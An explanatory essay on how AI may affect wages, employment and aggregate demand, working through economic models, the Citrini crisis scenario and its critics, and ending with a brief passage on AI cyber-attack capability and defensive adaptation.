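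The lump-of-labour fallacy is the belief that an economy contains a fixed amount of work, so that any work done by a machine leaves less for people. Rejecting it does not show that new work will arrive quickly or pay as well as the old. Korinek and colleagues cite estimates that new tasks for American workers appeared about as fast as old ones were automated from 1947 to 1987, but only about half as fast from 1987 to 2017.

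### Three scenarios for 2030

Korinek and colleagues built a model of the US economy up to 2030 in which all five can change. Firms produce output from a very large number of pieces of work, such as individual contract reviews, and give each one to a person or a machine, whichever is cheaper. The elasticity of substitution between pieces of work is 0.5, so they are complements. People work either in cognitive occupations (management, professional, sales and office jobs), which make up 62 percent of employment, or in other occupations, which AI does not affect directly.

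In the middle scenario, called "substantial", AI can do 30 percent of the economy's work by 2030. The calculation then runs as follows:

1. Firms use AI for 40 percent of the work it can do, which is 12 percent of all work.
2. In three-quarters of those uses, AI replaces the worker instead of assisting one. This automates 9 percent of all work.
3. One new human task appears for every four that AI automates, so the net loss is a little under 7 percent of all work, or 11 percent of cognitive work.
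4. Automation lowers costs and raises output, which increases demand for the work that still needs people. Most of that work is cognitive, so many of the displaced workers are needed in the same group of occupations. Cognitive employment has to fall by only 4 to 5 percent.
5. The remaining displaced workers have to find jobs in other occupations. This takes time, and some are unemployed while they search.

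The three scenarios differ in their assumptions about AI and about how easily workers can move.

| | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all work that AI can do | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Share of that work for which firms use AI | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Share of AI use that replaces the worker | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| Cost saving where firms use AI | 26% | 36% | 55% |
| New human tasks per automated task | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
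| **Results in 2030** | | | |
| GDP, compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| Average wage, compared with no AI | +0.7% | +2.1% | +9.7% |
| Wage in cognitive occupations | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% |
| Wage in other occupations | +1.1% | +5.9% | +33.6% |
| Labour share of income (60% without AI) | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
| Cognitive employment since mid-2026 | −0.5% | −3.9% | −21.5% |
| Unemployment (3.8% without AI) | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

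The simple inference is that 30 percent of jobs would disappear in the substantial scenario and 50 percent in the extreme one. In the model, unemployment rises by less than 1 percentage point in the first scenario and by about 8 points in the second. Even so, the extreme scenario would be worse than any US recession since the Second World War. Almost 18 percent of cognitive workers would be unemployed, and the rest would earn less than they would without AI.

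When wages adjust faster, AI causes less unemployment but leads to lower pay. Korinek and colleagues assume that the cognitive wage closes half of the gap to its market-clearing level each year. If it adjusted immediately, only 2.6 percent of cognitive workers would be unemployed in the extreme scenario, but the cognitive wage would be 42 percent lower than without AI. If it closed only a tenth of the gap each year, the wage would be 3 percent higher than without AI, but 24 percent of cognitive workers would be unemployed. A forecast that holds wages fixed therefore exaggerates the job losses and misses the pay cuts.

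These results follow from assumptions, and Korinek and colleagues assign no probabilities to them. The model leaves out advances in robotics and any fall in spending by displaced workers. It also treats all cognitive workers alike, so a sales clerk and a surgeon face the same risk.

### How the supply of capital can reverse the result

Whether the average wage rises or falls depends on how easily the economy can add machines. All income goes either to workers or to owners of capital, so they have to share any gain in productivity. For small changes,

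0.6 × (change in wage) + 0.4 × (change in the price of renting capital) = productivity gain

The weights are the shares of income that go to labour and capital without AI. In the substantial scenario, the productivity gain is about 3 percent. If the rental price of capital stays the same, workers receive the whole gain and the wage rises by 5 percent. But automation increases the demand for machines, which raises their rental price. If the rental price rises by 4.6 percent, 1.8 percentage points of the gain go to capital and the wage rises by only 2 percent. If it rises by more than 7.5 percent, the wage falls.

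Korinek and colleagues ran the extreme scenario with the same technology but four different values for the elasticity of capital supply, which here means how strongly the capital stock responds to the price of renting capital.

| Elasticity of capital supply | Capital stock | Yearly return to capital | GDP | Labour share | Average wage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +33.5% | 10.3% | +21.3% | 41.2% | −9.2% |
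| 3 | +56.3% | 8.3% | +32.4% | 45.2% | +9.7% |
| 6 | +67.1% | 7.5% | +37.2% | 46.9% | +18.3% |
| Infinite | +82.2% | 6.5% | +43.3% | 49.1% | +30.1% |

In the first row, firms want many more machines but supply responds weakly. The yearly cost of renting a machine is the return to its owner plus 5 percent for wear, so it rises from 11.5 to 15.3 percent of the machine's value, an increase of a third. GDP is 21.3 percent higher than without AI, but workers receive 41.2 percent of it instead of 60. Their total pay is therefore

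1.213 × 41.2 / 60 = 0.83

of what it would have been, a fall of 17 percent. The average wage falls by less because it counts only people who still have jobs. In the last row, the same calculation gives a rise of 17 percent.

An analyst could follow the effects of automation through every product and labour market but still assume that firms can rent any number of machines at today's price. That analyst would predict that the average wage rises by 30 percent. If the elasticity of machine supply is 1, the average wage instead falls by 9 percent.

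Korinek and colleagues use a value of 3 for their main results. This is half of a long-run estimate, because the long run here means decades, but it is more than five years of saving at historical rates would produce. Their reason is that much of the new capital would be computing equipment, which companies finance on a world market and can build in a year or two. This is true of data centres, but new chip factories take longer, and chips were the scarce input in 2026, so a value below 3 is plausible for the years up to 2030. The model also leaves out the fact that rapid growth tends to raise interest rates. Korinek and colleagues say that including this could substantially raise the return to capital, which would leave less of the gain for workers.

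Lower wages can also reduce the supply of capital, because workers save part of what they earn. Edhan and Hellman (2026), in *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy*, model an economy in which rapid automation can undermine itself by reducing the wages that help finance it. In the model, this limit no longer applies once machine owners save enough from their own income to finance all further automation.

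The size of the cost saving matters too. If a firm replaces a worker who does a task for $100 with a machine that does it for $99, the $100 of pay disappears, but society gains only $1. Economists call this "so-so automation". Korinek and colleagues model a case that combines the AI capabilities of their substantial scenario with the rate of worker replacement and difficulty in changing occupation of their extreme scenario. It also assumes a capital elasticity of 1 and no new tasks. GDP rises by 7.2 percent, but keeping cognitive workers' income where it would have been without AI would take 84 percent of that gain.

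### Comparative advantage and the cost of compute

Some economists reply that people will always have work because of comparative advantage, which depends on relative costs rather than absolute ability. Economic Forces gives the example of an AI that is 100 times better than people at coding and 10 times better at in-person care. When the AI does care work that would take a person an hour, it gives up coding that would take a person ten hours. A person doing the same care work gives up only one hour of coding. People therefore have a comparative advantage in care, although the AI is better at both.

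The comparative advantage argument correctly shows that people can be useful even if they are worse than AI at everything, but it doesn't establish what they will earn. Suppose an hour of an AI's time replaces ten hours of human care. If that hour costs $50, nobody will pay a human carer more than $5 an hour for the same service. If it costs $5, the limit falls to 50 cents an hour, and people can't live on that wage even though they still have a comparative advantage in care.

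The most a human worker can charge depends on the price of compute, which depends on how scarce it is. Suppose coding still sells for $20 per human hour and an AI does 100 human hours of coding in an hour. An hour of its time then earns $2,000 in coding, and its owner won't use it for care unless care pays as much. If the AI does ten human hours of care in an hour, a human carer can charge up to $200 an hour. As companies build more chips, they will run out of coding jobs worth $20 per human hour, and the price of the AI's time will fall towards the cost of supplying it, which lowers the most a carer can charge. Comparative advantage therefore protects wages best while compute is scarce.

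More machines raise wages in the capital-supply test but not in the coding and care example, because only the first includes work that still needs people. In the model of Korinek and colleagues, machines can't do the work of electricians or nursing assistants, so cheap machines make that work more valuable. In the coding and care example, the AI can do everything, so cheap machines compete with people in all work. Edhan and Hellman find the same reversal in their model, where adding artificial labour raises total pay if it is a weak enough substitute for human labour and lowers it if it is a strong one.

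Workers' pay could rise even if machines could do all valuable work and labour's share of income shrank. Edhan and Hellman describe work by the economist Pascual Restrepo in which that share approaches zero as compute expands. If it fell from 60 percent to 1 percent while output grew a hundredfold, workers' total pay would rise by two-thirds.

### Horses and bank tellers

People who doubt the comparative-advantage argument often compare workers to horses. The United States had about 25 million horses and mules around 1920 and about 3 million by 1960, after tractors and trucks had taken over most of their work. Horses still had a comparative advantage in the jobs where tractors outperformed them least. But for most horses, the value of that work fell below the cost of feed and stabling, so owners stopped breeding them.

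The comparison with horses shows that workers can keep a comparative advantage and still earn too little to cover their upkeep. It is less useful for predicting how people would live, because people, unlike horses, can learn a new trade, own machines and vote for pensions, so their income need not fall as far as their wages. The analogy also assumes that machines become better than people at nearly everything, as tractors and trucks became better than horses at pulling and carrying.

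Economic Forces cites bank tellers as an optimistic example. Cash machines took over one of the tellers' main tasks but also made branches cheaper to run. Banks opened more branches, tellers moved into customer service and sales, and the number of tellers rose. Part of the increase probably came from US law relaxing its limits on opening branches over the same decades.

The increase in US teller jobs reversed from about 2010 to the early 2020s, when the number of tellers fell by roughly a third as customers moved to banking online and by phone. Cash machines had replaced one task in a branch and made the rest of the branch more worthwhile, but banking apps removed much of the reason to visit. An observer in 2005 would therefore have reached the opposite conclusion about automation's effect on teller jobs from an observer in 2022.

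The later decline in teller jobs still does not justify inferring job losses from the automation of tasks. US unemployment was very low in 2022, so the decline had not left the economy short of work. The case shows that demand can keep up employment in an occupation after one technology arrives but not after the next.

### When falling wages shrink the workforce

Korinek and colleagues assume that the size of the labour force is fixed. If people instead work less when wages fall, automation can reduce GDP for a time, even in a competitive economy without unemployment.

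A simple model shows how. Firms can produce in two ways. The old method combines capital K with labour L, while the new one uses capital alone:

old output = √(K × L)

new output = A × K

A is the productivity of automation, and the total stock of capital is fixed. People work less as the wage falls and stop altogether below a minimum called the reservation wage, perhaps because they can live on savings or benefits. At first A is too low for anyone to use automation. Once A exceeds what capital earns in the old method, owners begin to move their capital into automation. Workers then have less capital to work with, so their wage falls and some of them stop working.

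Suppose people initially work half the maximum they would ever be willing to work, and every quantity is indexed to 100 when automation first becomes worthwhile.

| Productivity of automation | Wage | Labour | GDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 141 | 71 | 59 | 91 |
| 200 | 50 | 0 | 100 |
| 300 | – | 0 | 150 |

GDP falls by about 9 percent and recovers only when the last person stops working. After that, it rises in proportion to the productivity of automation. A government that planned to support displaced workers from the proceeds of growth could lose tax revenue just when those workers needed help.

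The market in this model is efficient, so the fall in GDP does not mean that resources are wasted. People leave work because they value their time more than the wage, and GDP does not count that time. Workers are still worse off because in this model they own no capital.

The fall in GDP depends on two strong assumptions. The first is that people initially supply 1 percent less labour when the wage falls by 1 percent, and respond more strongly as it falls further. Most measured responses are weaker, and people who expect their wages to disappear might work more for a while, to save. The second is that the stock of capital is fixed. By the time GDP reaches its lowest point, capital earns 41 percent more than at the start, which would encourage people to build more of it. The model is therefore most relevant to automation that comes too quickly for investment to respond. Korinek and colleagues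 instead assume fixed labour and growing capital, and find that GDP rises in every scenario.

### Comparing exposed and unexposed workers

Total employment rises and falls for many reasons, so the effect of AI is hard to see in national statistics. Anthropic's *Labor market impacts of AI* (2026) explains that researchers therefore often compare workers whose tasks AI can do with workers whose tasks it can't. This comparison cancels out recessions, trade policy and other influences if they affect both groups equally, but it also cancels out any effect of AI that both groups share.

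In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used US payroll records covering 3.5 to 5 million employees a month to track employment from November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, to June 2026. They ranked occupations by exposure to AI. Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by 11 percent in the two most exposed fifths of occupations and grew by 10 percent in the other three. Young workers' employment in the exposed occupations was therefore 19 percent lower than if it had grown as fast as in the others (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81). Experienced workers showed no comparable gap.

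The loss due to AI depends on what would have happened without it, which this comparison can't show. The 19 percent figure is therefore not the share of young people's jobs that AI eliminated, even within exposed occupations. Total employment in the age group fell by 1.9 percent, while employment at all ages grew by 6 percent. If young people's employment would have grown by 10 percent in both the more and less exposed occupations without AI, they now have about 11 percent fewer jobs than they would have had. If it would have grown in neither, and the less exposed occupations expanded only because young people went there instead, the loss is about 2 percent.

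Brynjolfsson and colleagues found little change in how often young workers switched between more and less exposed occupations. That does not rule out young people finding work in less exposed occupations instead. Firms opened the employment gap by hiring fewer young people into exposed jobs rather than by dismissing more of them, and a graduate who takes a first job in a less exposed occupation does not count as having switched.

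The same problem applies to wages. In the extreme scenario of Korinek and colleagues, wages are 11.5 percent lower in cognitive occupations than they would be without AI, and 33.6 percent higher in other occupations. A study comparing the two groups would find that exposure to AI had reduced relative pay by 34 percent, even though the average wage had risen by 9.7 percent. Part of the gap exists because AI raises wages in the comparison group.

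Studies of individual firms and workers have the same limitation. *Payrolls to Prompts* (2026) tracks what thousands of firms spent on online freelancers and AI services from 2021 to 2025. It finds that the firms replaced labour with AI, but spending records can't show whether the freelancers found other work. *Signaling in the Age of AI* (2025) examines workers who gained access to an AI tool for writing cover letters. Using the tool appeared to raise their chance of a callback by 3.2 percentage points, or 44 percent of the usual rate. This is roughly the effect of giving one worker access while market conditions stay the same. If every applicant used such a tool, they could not all move ahead of each other, and employers might stop trusting cover letters.

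Exposure studies also have ordinary statistical problems. Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market is still in the first inning* warns that results may depend heavily on how researchers define exposure and use. Brynjolfsson and colleagues obtained similar results with five other measures of exposure, but the gap between the most and least exposed young workers shrank from 18 to 9 percentage points when they accounted for education. For 2022 to 2024, that gap was 13 points in the payroll data but only 2 in a large census survey, although the two sources agreed closely for professional, information and financial services. Some of the workers missing from the payroll data may have moved to firms outside the sample. Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not claim to measure what AI caused.

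To estimate an economy-wide effect from such comparisons, economists need a model of everything that adjusts. Althoff and Reichardt are developing one in which workers build skills over their careers and choose occupations as wages and prices change. The estimate depends on the model's assumptions as well as on the data. National statistics may eventually help economists choose between those assumptions, but they can't yet. The three scenarios of Korinek and colleagues all start from the same measurements in 2026, and almost all of the difference between them appears after 2027.

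## The claim that automation destroys its own demand

In the scenarios of Korinek and colleagues, firms do not lose sales when displaced workers cut their spending. Some people think this leaves out the main danger, because most households live on wages, and if firms everywhere replace their workers, it is not obvious who will buy what the machines produce. Their worry is based on a real effect, but they often count the wages that workers lose without counting the income that others gain.

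### The Citrini scenario

The best-known recent version is CitriniResearch's *The Consequences of Abundant Intelligence* (2026), often called "The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis". Citrini is a market research firm, and it wrote the essay as a memo to investors from June 2028. The preface calls it "a scenario, not a prediction". The chain of events runs as follows:

1. AI improves, and companies lay off white-collar workers. Profits rise, and companies spend part of the savings on more AI.
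2. The displaced workers take worse jobs, which pushes down wages there too. One product manager goes from earning $180,000 at Salesforce to $45,000 driving for Uber.
3. These workers spend less. The effect is large because the top tenth of earners account for more than half of US consumer spending.
4. Companies that sell to consumers lose revenue and automate further to protect their profits, which brings more layoffs.

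In CitriniResearch's scenario, US unemployment reaches 10.2 percent by June 2028 and the S&P 500 has fallen 38 percent from its peak. Labour's share of income has dropped from 56 to 46 percent in four years. Software companies have defaulted on loans, and investors have begun to doubt the $13 trillion mortgage market. CitriniResearch uses the term "Ghost GDP" for output that appears in the national accounts but "never circulates through the real economy".

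The essay argues that neither lower investment nor interest rate cuts would stop the spiral. Falling sales would normally make companies invest less, including in AI. But a company that used to spend $100 million on employees and $5 million on AI might now spend $70 million and $20 million, so its AI budget grows while its total costs fall. Central banks would normally cut interest rates, but in the essay this fails because AI would still do the product manager's work for $200 a month.

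The essay appeared on a Sunday in February 2026. The next day the S&P 500 fell by 1 percent, and DoorDash, a delivery company whose business collapses in the scenario, closed 6.6 percent lower, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). The fall in the whole market is weak evidence that investors believed the essay, because Newser's *Dow Drops 822 Points After Trump Ramps Up New Tariffs* (2026) lists tariffs as the first cause. IBM lost 13 percent that day, but after a separate announcement by Anthropic, according to The Edge Singapore. In Noahpinion's *The Citrini post is just a scary bedtime story*, the economics writer Noah Smith doubts that the essay told professional analysts anything new about companies such as Visa, and suspects that traders panicked together.

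### Every dollar of output is someone's income

The economist Brian Albrecht, who writes Economic Forces, replied that "Ghost GDP" cannot exist. GDP can be measured as everything the economy produces or as all the income people earn from producing it, and the two totals are equal by definition. In the essay's example, the company cuts its payroll by $30 million, of which $15 million goes to AI suppliers and $15 million goes to the company's owners as profit or to its customers as lower prices. Total spending falls only if the suppliers, owners and customers spend less of the money than the workers did.

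A simple example shows when that happens. Suppose an economy without government or foreign trade produces 100. Workers earn 60 and spend all of it. Owners earn 40, spend half and save half. Firms invest 20, the same amount that owners save. AI then raises the amount the economy could produce to 110 and lowers labour's share of income from 60 to 50 percent.

| | Before AI | After AI, investment rises | After AI, investment stays the same |
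|---|---|---|---|
| Wages, all spent | 60 | 55 | 40 |
| Profits | 40 | 55 | 40 |
| Owners' consumption | 20 | 27.5 | 20 |
| Investment | 20 | 27.5 | 20 |
| Total spending, income and output | 100 | 110 | 80 |

In the middle column, firms invest everything that owners save, and output reaches its new potential. In the last column, firms see no reason to invest more than before. If they produced 110, they could sell only 102.5, so they cut production. That reduces wages and profits, which reduces spending again, until output settles at 80.

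Output equals income in all three columns. The identity therefore shows that "Ghost GDP" is a confused idea, but it can't show which column the economy will end up in. It also held in 2009, when US output fell. Citadel Securities' *2026 global intelligence crisis* (2026), a reply by a large trading firm, argues that demand cannot collapse while measured output rises. That is true, but in the Citrini scenario real GDP is shrinking by the second quarter of 2027.

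### Investment, prices and the cost of compute

The critics also argue that particular forces, including investment, would keep the economy out of the last column. Economic Forces points out that the scenario includes hundreds of billions of dollars of spending on data centres, which absorbs savings. But this spending is too small to settle the matter. US output is about $28 trillion a year, so a ten-percentage-point fall in labour's share moves about $2.8 trillion a year from workers to owners. In the scenario, the largest cloud companies spend $150–200 billion a quarter on data centres, or at most $800 billion a year. They were already spending $156 billion a quarter in early 2026, so little of this would be new. Owners' consumption or other kinds of investment would have to fill most of the gap.

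Falling prices might also limit the loss of demand. In Marginal Revolution's *Is there an aggregate demand problem in an AGI world?*, Tyler Cowen argues that AI companies can't earn billions from a flood of new goods unless prices are low enough for most people to buy them. Lower prices also make people's existing money worth more, and Cowen expects them to spend it on remarkable new products. This is a good argument about where the economy would eventually settle, but it is weaker for the first few years, because employers rarely cut pay and many prices change slowly. Mortgage payments are also fixed in dollars, so a general fall in wages and prices makes them harder to meet. And AI companies' revenue doesn't have to come from consumers at first, since in the essay it comes from other companies' payrolls.

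Citadel Securities adds that replacing white-collar workers would take far more compute than companies now use. Rising demand would make compute more expensive, and automation would stop wherever it cost more than a person. How soon that happens depends on the initial gap between the two costs. The product manager cost $15,000 a month and the AI costs $200, so the price of AI could rise 75-fold before the company preferred the manager. Even if the manager worked for the $45,000 a year that driving pays, the price could rise almost 19-fold. The $200 figure is fictional, and a real agent doing all of a manager's work might cost much more. But the rise of about 30 percent in chip rental prices in early 2026 would hardly affect a decision like this one.

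Each of these forces is real, and Economic Forces is right that Citrini's essay neglects them. Whether they are strong enough to prevent a slump depends on their size and speed, which the critics mostly leave open. Noahpinion complains that the essay has no explicit model, so readers can't tell what it assumes about the economy. Several economists have since built models that can produce a slump.

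### A slump caused by saving

In *Macroeconomic Policies for AI*, Fornaro and Wolf (2026) derive a slump from two ordinary assumptions. First, workers spend everything they earn, while owners of capital value wealth for its own sake and save a larger share of their income as they get richer. Second, dollar wages adjust slowly, and so do prices, because wages are part of firms' costs. If wages and prices adjusted immediately, the economy would always return to full employment.

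Write J for the share of tasks that firms automate. In the model, J is also the share of income that goes to capital. Workers spend exactly what they earn, so the rest of output, J × Y, has to match what owners consume and firms invest:

J × Y = owners' consumption + investment

Suppose the central bank holds the real interest rate constant. In the model, owners' consumption and investment then depend only on total capital income, J × Y, so the equation fixes that total whatever J is. This is why profits stayed at 40 in the last column of the table. If J rises, output Y must fall in the same proportion.

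In Fornaro and Wolf's numerical example, capital's share rises from 40 to 43 percent. With full employment, output would eventually grow by 10 percent. With a constant real interest rate, the formula gives a 7 percent fall in output (0.40 / 0.43 = 0.93). Workers' income falls by 12 percent, because they receive a smaller share of a smaller output. Investment doesn't rise, because firms expect weak sales.

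In this model, a three-point shift in income is enough to cause a lasting fall in demand, but only if the central bank does nothing about it. This contradicts part of the reply by Citadel Securities, which lists near-total replacement of labour among the conditions for such a fall.

If the central bank cuts interest rates when demand is weak, owners save less, firms invest more, and the same technology produces a boom. Workers' consumption drops at first, but once output is 10 percent higher, they consume about 4 or 5 percent more than before. The Citrini essay is therefore wrong to dismiss rate cuts on the grounds that AI would still be cheaper than the product manager. A rate cut only has to raise spending enough for somebody to hire the manager for other work.

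Fornaro and Wolf identify two limits to what the central bank can do. The first is inflation. If automation reduces the demand for labour, keeping everyone employed requires lower real wages. If employers won't cut pay in dollars, real wages can fall only when prices rise. Higher productivity pushes prices down, but in the numerical example this effect is weaker at first. The central bank then faces fast productivity growth, a weak job market and high inflation together, and keeping inflation at its target would reduce employment.

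The second limit is that interest rates can't fall far below zero. In the model, the rate needed for full employment rises at first because firms are investing heavily, then falls as workers' lower share of income holds back consumption. In one version, it reaches zero and the economy gets stuck below full employment. That version starts with a real interest rate of only 0.5 percent and does not let the real rate go below zero. With expected inflation of 2 percent, a central bank could lower the real rate to −2 percent by cutting its nominal rate to zero, so it would have more room than this version allows.

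Governments can help by subsidising employment or cutting taxes on labour. In the model, a tax on owners pays for the subsidy. The subsidy reduces inflation by lowering firms' costs, and it moves income to people who will spend it. Fornaro and Wolf do not predict a slump. They note that if people expect AI to speed up growth, firms may invest more and owners may consume more, which would raise demand.

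### The layoff trap

*The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) explains why firms would still automate even if layoffs destroy demand for what they sell. A firm that automates keeps the whole cost saving but shares the lost demand with its competitors. The competitors' share of that loss is an externality, a cost that one party imposes on others, like pollution.

Suppose a worker costs $100 and AI does the same task for $30, so automating it saves $70. Displaced workers replace 30 percent of their income, through new jobs or benefits, and lose $70 each. They would have spent half of that on the industry's products, so the industry loses $35 of sales per automated task. With ten equal firms, the firm that automates the task bears only $3.50 of this. Some tasks are harder to hand over than others, so suppose the extra cost of integrating AI rises steadily from nothing for the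 easiest task to $100 for the hardest. Each firm automates until that cost uses up its gain:

one firm's choice = (70 − 3.50) / 100 = 66.5 percent of tasks

the choice that maximises total profit = (70 − 35) / 100 = 35 percent of tasks

If the firms could agree to stop at 35 percent, automation would raise profit by about $6 per job they started with. At 66.5 percent, it raises profit by about $1. A less efficient AI can leave the firms poorer than if none had automated. If it costs $80 instead of $30, automating a task saves $20. A firm still gains on its easiest tasks because it loses only $3.50 of sales on each, but the industry loses $35, so the firms end up poorer when they all automate. Knowing this doesn't help any single firm, because automating raises its profit whatever the others do.

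More competition makes the problem worse, because each firm bears a smaller share of the lost sales. A monopolist would bear the whole loss and choose 35 percent automation. Lower wages don't remove the problem, because a firm still bears only a tenth of the loss in demand it causes. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas conclude that the remedy is a tax on each automated task equal to the loss that falls on other firms, here $31.50. In their model, a basic income helps people but does not change how much firms automate.

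These results depend heavily on how the owners use their gains. The main version of the model assumes that they spend nothing on the industry's products, but in an extension, Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas let them spend part of their profits there. The externality disappears if owners spend at least $35 of each $70 saved. With the $80 AI, they save only $20, which is less than the $35 they would have to spend, so their spending can't remove the externality.

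But the extension leaves out the AI suppliers, who also receive money that used to go to workers. When the AI costs $30, suppliers and owners together receive the full $100 that the worker cost. If both groups spend at the same rate, they need to spend only 35 percent of it to replace the lost sales. The same is true when the AI costs $80, the case that looked hopeless, because suppliers then receive $80 and owners $20.

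Workers are just as unlikely to spend half their income on the products of one industry as AI suppliers are to spend a third of theirs. The assumption about workers makes sense only if the "industry" is a large part of the economy, and then it also includes most of what owners and suppliers buy. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas argue that a model with many industries would show a larger problem, because layoffs in one would reduce sales in all the others. The lost wages would have that effect, but the new profits would also be spent across all industries.

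The main version also holds production constant. Each task yields the same output whether a person or an AI does it, so weaker demand lowers prices and leaves output unchanged. The losses are in dollars, and each remaining dollar buys more. The model shows how competition can lead firms to automate too much, but it does not show output collapsing as in the Citrini scenario. Such a collapse requires prices to fall slowly, as they do in Fornaro and Wolf's model. Their slump involves the same externality, and a central bank can offset it by raising total spending without changing any firm's reasons to automate.

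### Could growth turn negative?

*Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?* (Imas, 2026) examines the most extreme possibility. On a hypothetical island, 100 workers catch fish and pick coconuts for 10 owners. If machines take over the fishing, the workers can all pick coconuts, and everybody may be better off. But if machines take over both jobs, the workers earn nothing. Each owner can eat only 10 fish and 10 coconuts a day, so the island produces 200 items a day, although its machines could produce 10,000.

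Output falls on the island because the owners already have all they want, wages have disappeared and nobody has a reason to invest. In a modern economy, output would fall this way only if interest rates also could not fall far enough to revive investment and the government did nothing to change people's incomes.

Imas gives a numerical example without investment. People buy a basic amount of goods whatever their income. Workers spend 90 percent of what they earn on top of that, and owners spend 20 percent. Total output is then

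output = basic consumption / (1 − average share of income spent)

Suppose workers spend 90 percent of their income and capital owners spend 20 percent, in addition to basic consumption of 38. At first, labour's share of income is 60 percent, so the average spending rate is 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 62 percent, and output is 38 / (1 − 0.62) = 100. AI then cuts labour's share to 5 percent, which lowers the average rate to 23.5 percent. Lower prices raise basic consumption only to 40, because people soon have enough, so output falls to 40 / (1 − 0.235), or about 52.

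Imas thinks negative growth is unlikely, partly because labour's share would have to fall very far. But the example doesn't support that reason. With basic consumption of 40, output falls below 100 once labour's share drops below 57 percent, only three points below its starting level. If lower prices raised basic consumption to 60, the threshold would be 29 percent, and at 80 no fall in labour's share could reduce output. The result depends much more on how far purchases rise when prices fall.

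The historical evidence on that question supports the critics. Citadel Securities notes that John Maynard Keynes predicted in 1930 that people would work 15 hours a week by the early twenty-first century. Productivity grew about as much as he expected, but people used most of the gain to consume more. Imas cites international travel and video games as things that earlier generations never thought of wanting. But this evidence mostly concerns people who still had wages, so it is weaker evidence on whether a small group of very rich owners would find enough to buy.

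Investment could also fill the gap in demand. Imas calculates that, in a version with investment, firms would have to invest more than half of output, up from 15 percent, to keep output at 100. An economy rapidly replacing people with machines might invest far more than usual, but investing half of output would be extraordinary.

Growth can also turn negative for the opposite reason, when people save too little. Imas describes a model by Seth Benzell and colleagues in which young workers' savings pay for the economy's machines. As durable software accumulates, firms need fewer new programmers, wages fall and young people save less. In one simulation, national income first rises by 7.8 percent and then falls to 4.2 percent below where it started, while the stock of capital shrinks by 65 percent. With a much higher saving rate, people end up permanently better off. So the same fall in wages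 can shrink the economy either because owners save too much or because workers save too little. A forecaster who expects either has to say which, because more spending would help in the first case but could make the second worse.

### What each side needs, and what can be measured

| | A slump requires | The critics require | What to measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Displaced workers | Most find no comparable work for years | New jobs or benefits replace most of their income | Unemployment and the later earnings of people who were laid off |
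| Owners and AI suppliers | They save more than firms want to invest | They consume or invest what workers used to spend | Total consumption and investment |
| Wages and prices | They adjust slowly | They fall quickly, without a wave of defaults | Pay, inflation and missed loan payments |
| Interest rates | The central bank can't or won't cut them enough | There is enough room to cut | The policy rate and the rate of inflation |
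| Compute | It stays much cheaper than people | It becomes dearer as demand grows | The full cost of an AI agent compared with a salary |

A falling labour share alone does not show which side is right. By CitriniResearch's own figures, the US labour share fell from 64 percent in 1974 to 56 percent in 2024, while the economy kept growing. British wages stagnated in the early industrial revolution while output per person rose, a period economists call the Engels' pause (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Citadel Securities demolishes viral AI doomsday essay*). These shifts took decades, so investment, prices and policy had time to adjust, whereas a ten-point fall in four years would leave much less time.

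High unemployment alone would not show that automation had caused a demand slump. In the extreme scenario of Korinek and colleagues, unemployment reaches 11.9 percent, above the 10.2 percent in Citrini's scenario, while GDP is 32 percent higher than it would be without AI. People in the Korinek scenario are out of work because they are slow to change occupations, so extra spending would do little to help them. In a demand slump, total spending falls and firms leave both workers and machines idle.

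Profits are more informative. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas say that falling profits during mass layoffs would be the sign of their trap, because cost-cutting technology would normally raise profits. Lichtenberg reports that analysts at the Bank of America Institute saw the reverse in February 2026, with profits rising relative to wages. That fits a shift of income towards owners, but not yet a shortage of customers.

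In early 2026 Citadel Securities cited unemployment of 4.28 percent, an 11 percent rise over the year in job postings for software engineers, and a stable share of people using AI daily at work. These figures count against a collapse having begun, but Citrini's scenario places most of the damage in 2027 and 2028. Its earlier markers include US job openings below 5.5 million in October 2026 and a fall in ten-year government bond yields from 4.3 to 3.2 percent over the following months.

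Interest rates are the most useful of these measures, because a shortage of demand should push them down. Furman's analysis of the data-centre boom finds that spending on AI is pushing them up. Fornaro and Wolf's model also has rates rising in the early years of automation, so rising rates do not rule out a later slump, though they would give central banks more room to cut if one came.

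## Growing attack capability and the response of defenders

One of Moll and Imas's conditions for double-digit growth is that AI-driven cyber incidents do not destroy economic value. Forecasts of such losses often go straight from "AI can now carry out this attack" to "harm will rise in proportion". That step holds the number of attackers, the defences they face and the damage from each attack fixed. Yearly harm depends on all three:

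harm = attempts × chance of success × damage per success

Suppose criminals make 10,000 attempts a year, 2 percent succeed, and each success costs the victim $1 million, for a total of $200 million. AI then makes attempts ten times as common and, if defences stay the same, twice as likely to succeed. The total rises twentyfold, to $4 billion. But if defenders facing the same attackers use AI to cut the success rate to 0.5 percent, and better backups halve the loss from each success, the total is $250 million, a quarter more than before AI.

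Greater capability doesn't automatically lead to more attempted attacks. An attacker also needs a motive, a way to profit and a willingness to risk prison, and AI may not make these more common. But when attacks take less effort, it becomes worthwhile to target small organisations that skilled criminals would have ignored before.

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) defines adaptation as reducing the expected harm from an AI capability that has already spread to a given extent. It distinguishes measures that avoid harmful uses from those that defend against them and those that remedy their effects. In the formula, these correspond roughly to fewer attempts, a lower chance of success and less damage per success.

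### A test without defenders

The best recent evidence on capability comes from the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. The institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a simulated company network with strong security controls and no deliberately planted way in. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the institute spent five months designing, building and securing the network. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra compromised it in all 12 of its runs, and GPT-6 Astra did so in all 11 of its completed runs. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The institute's chief executive wrote of the network that "we expected this range to hold for a lot longer."

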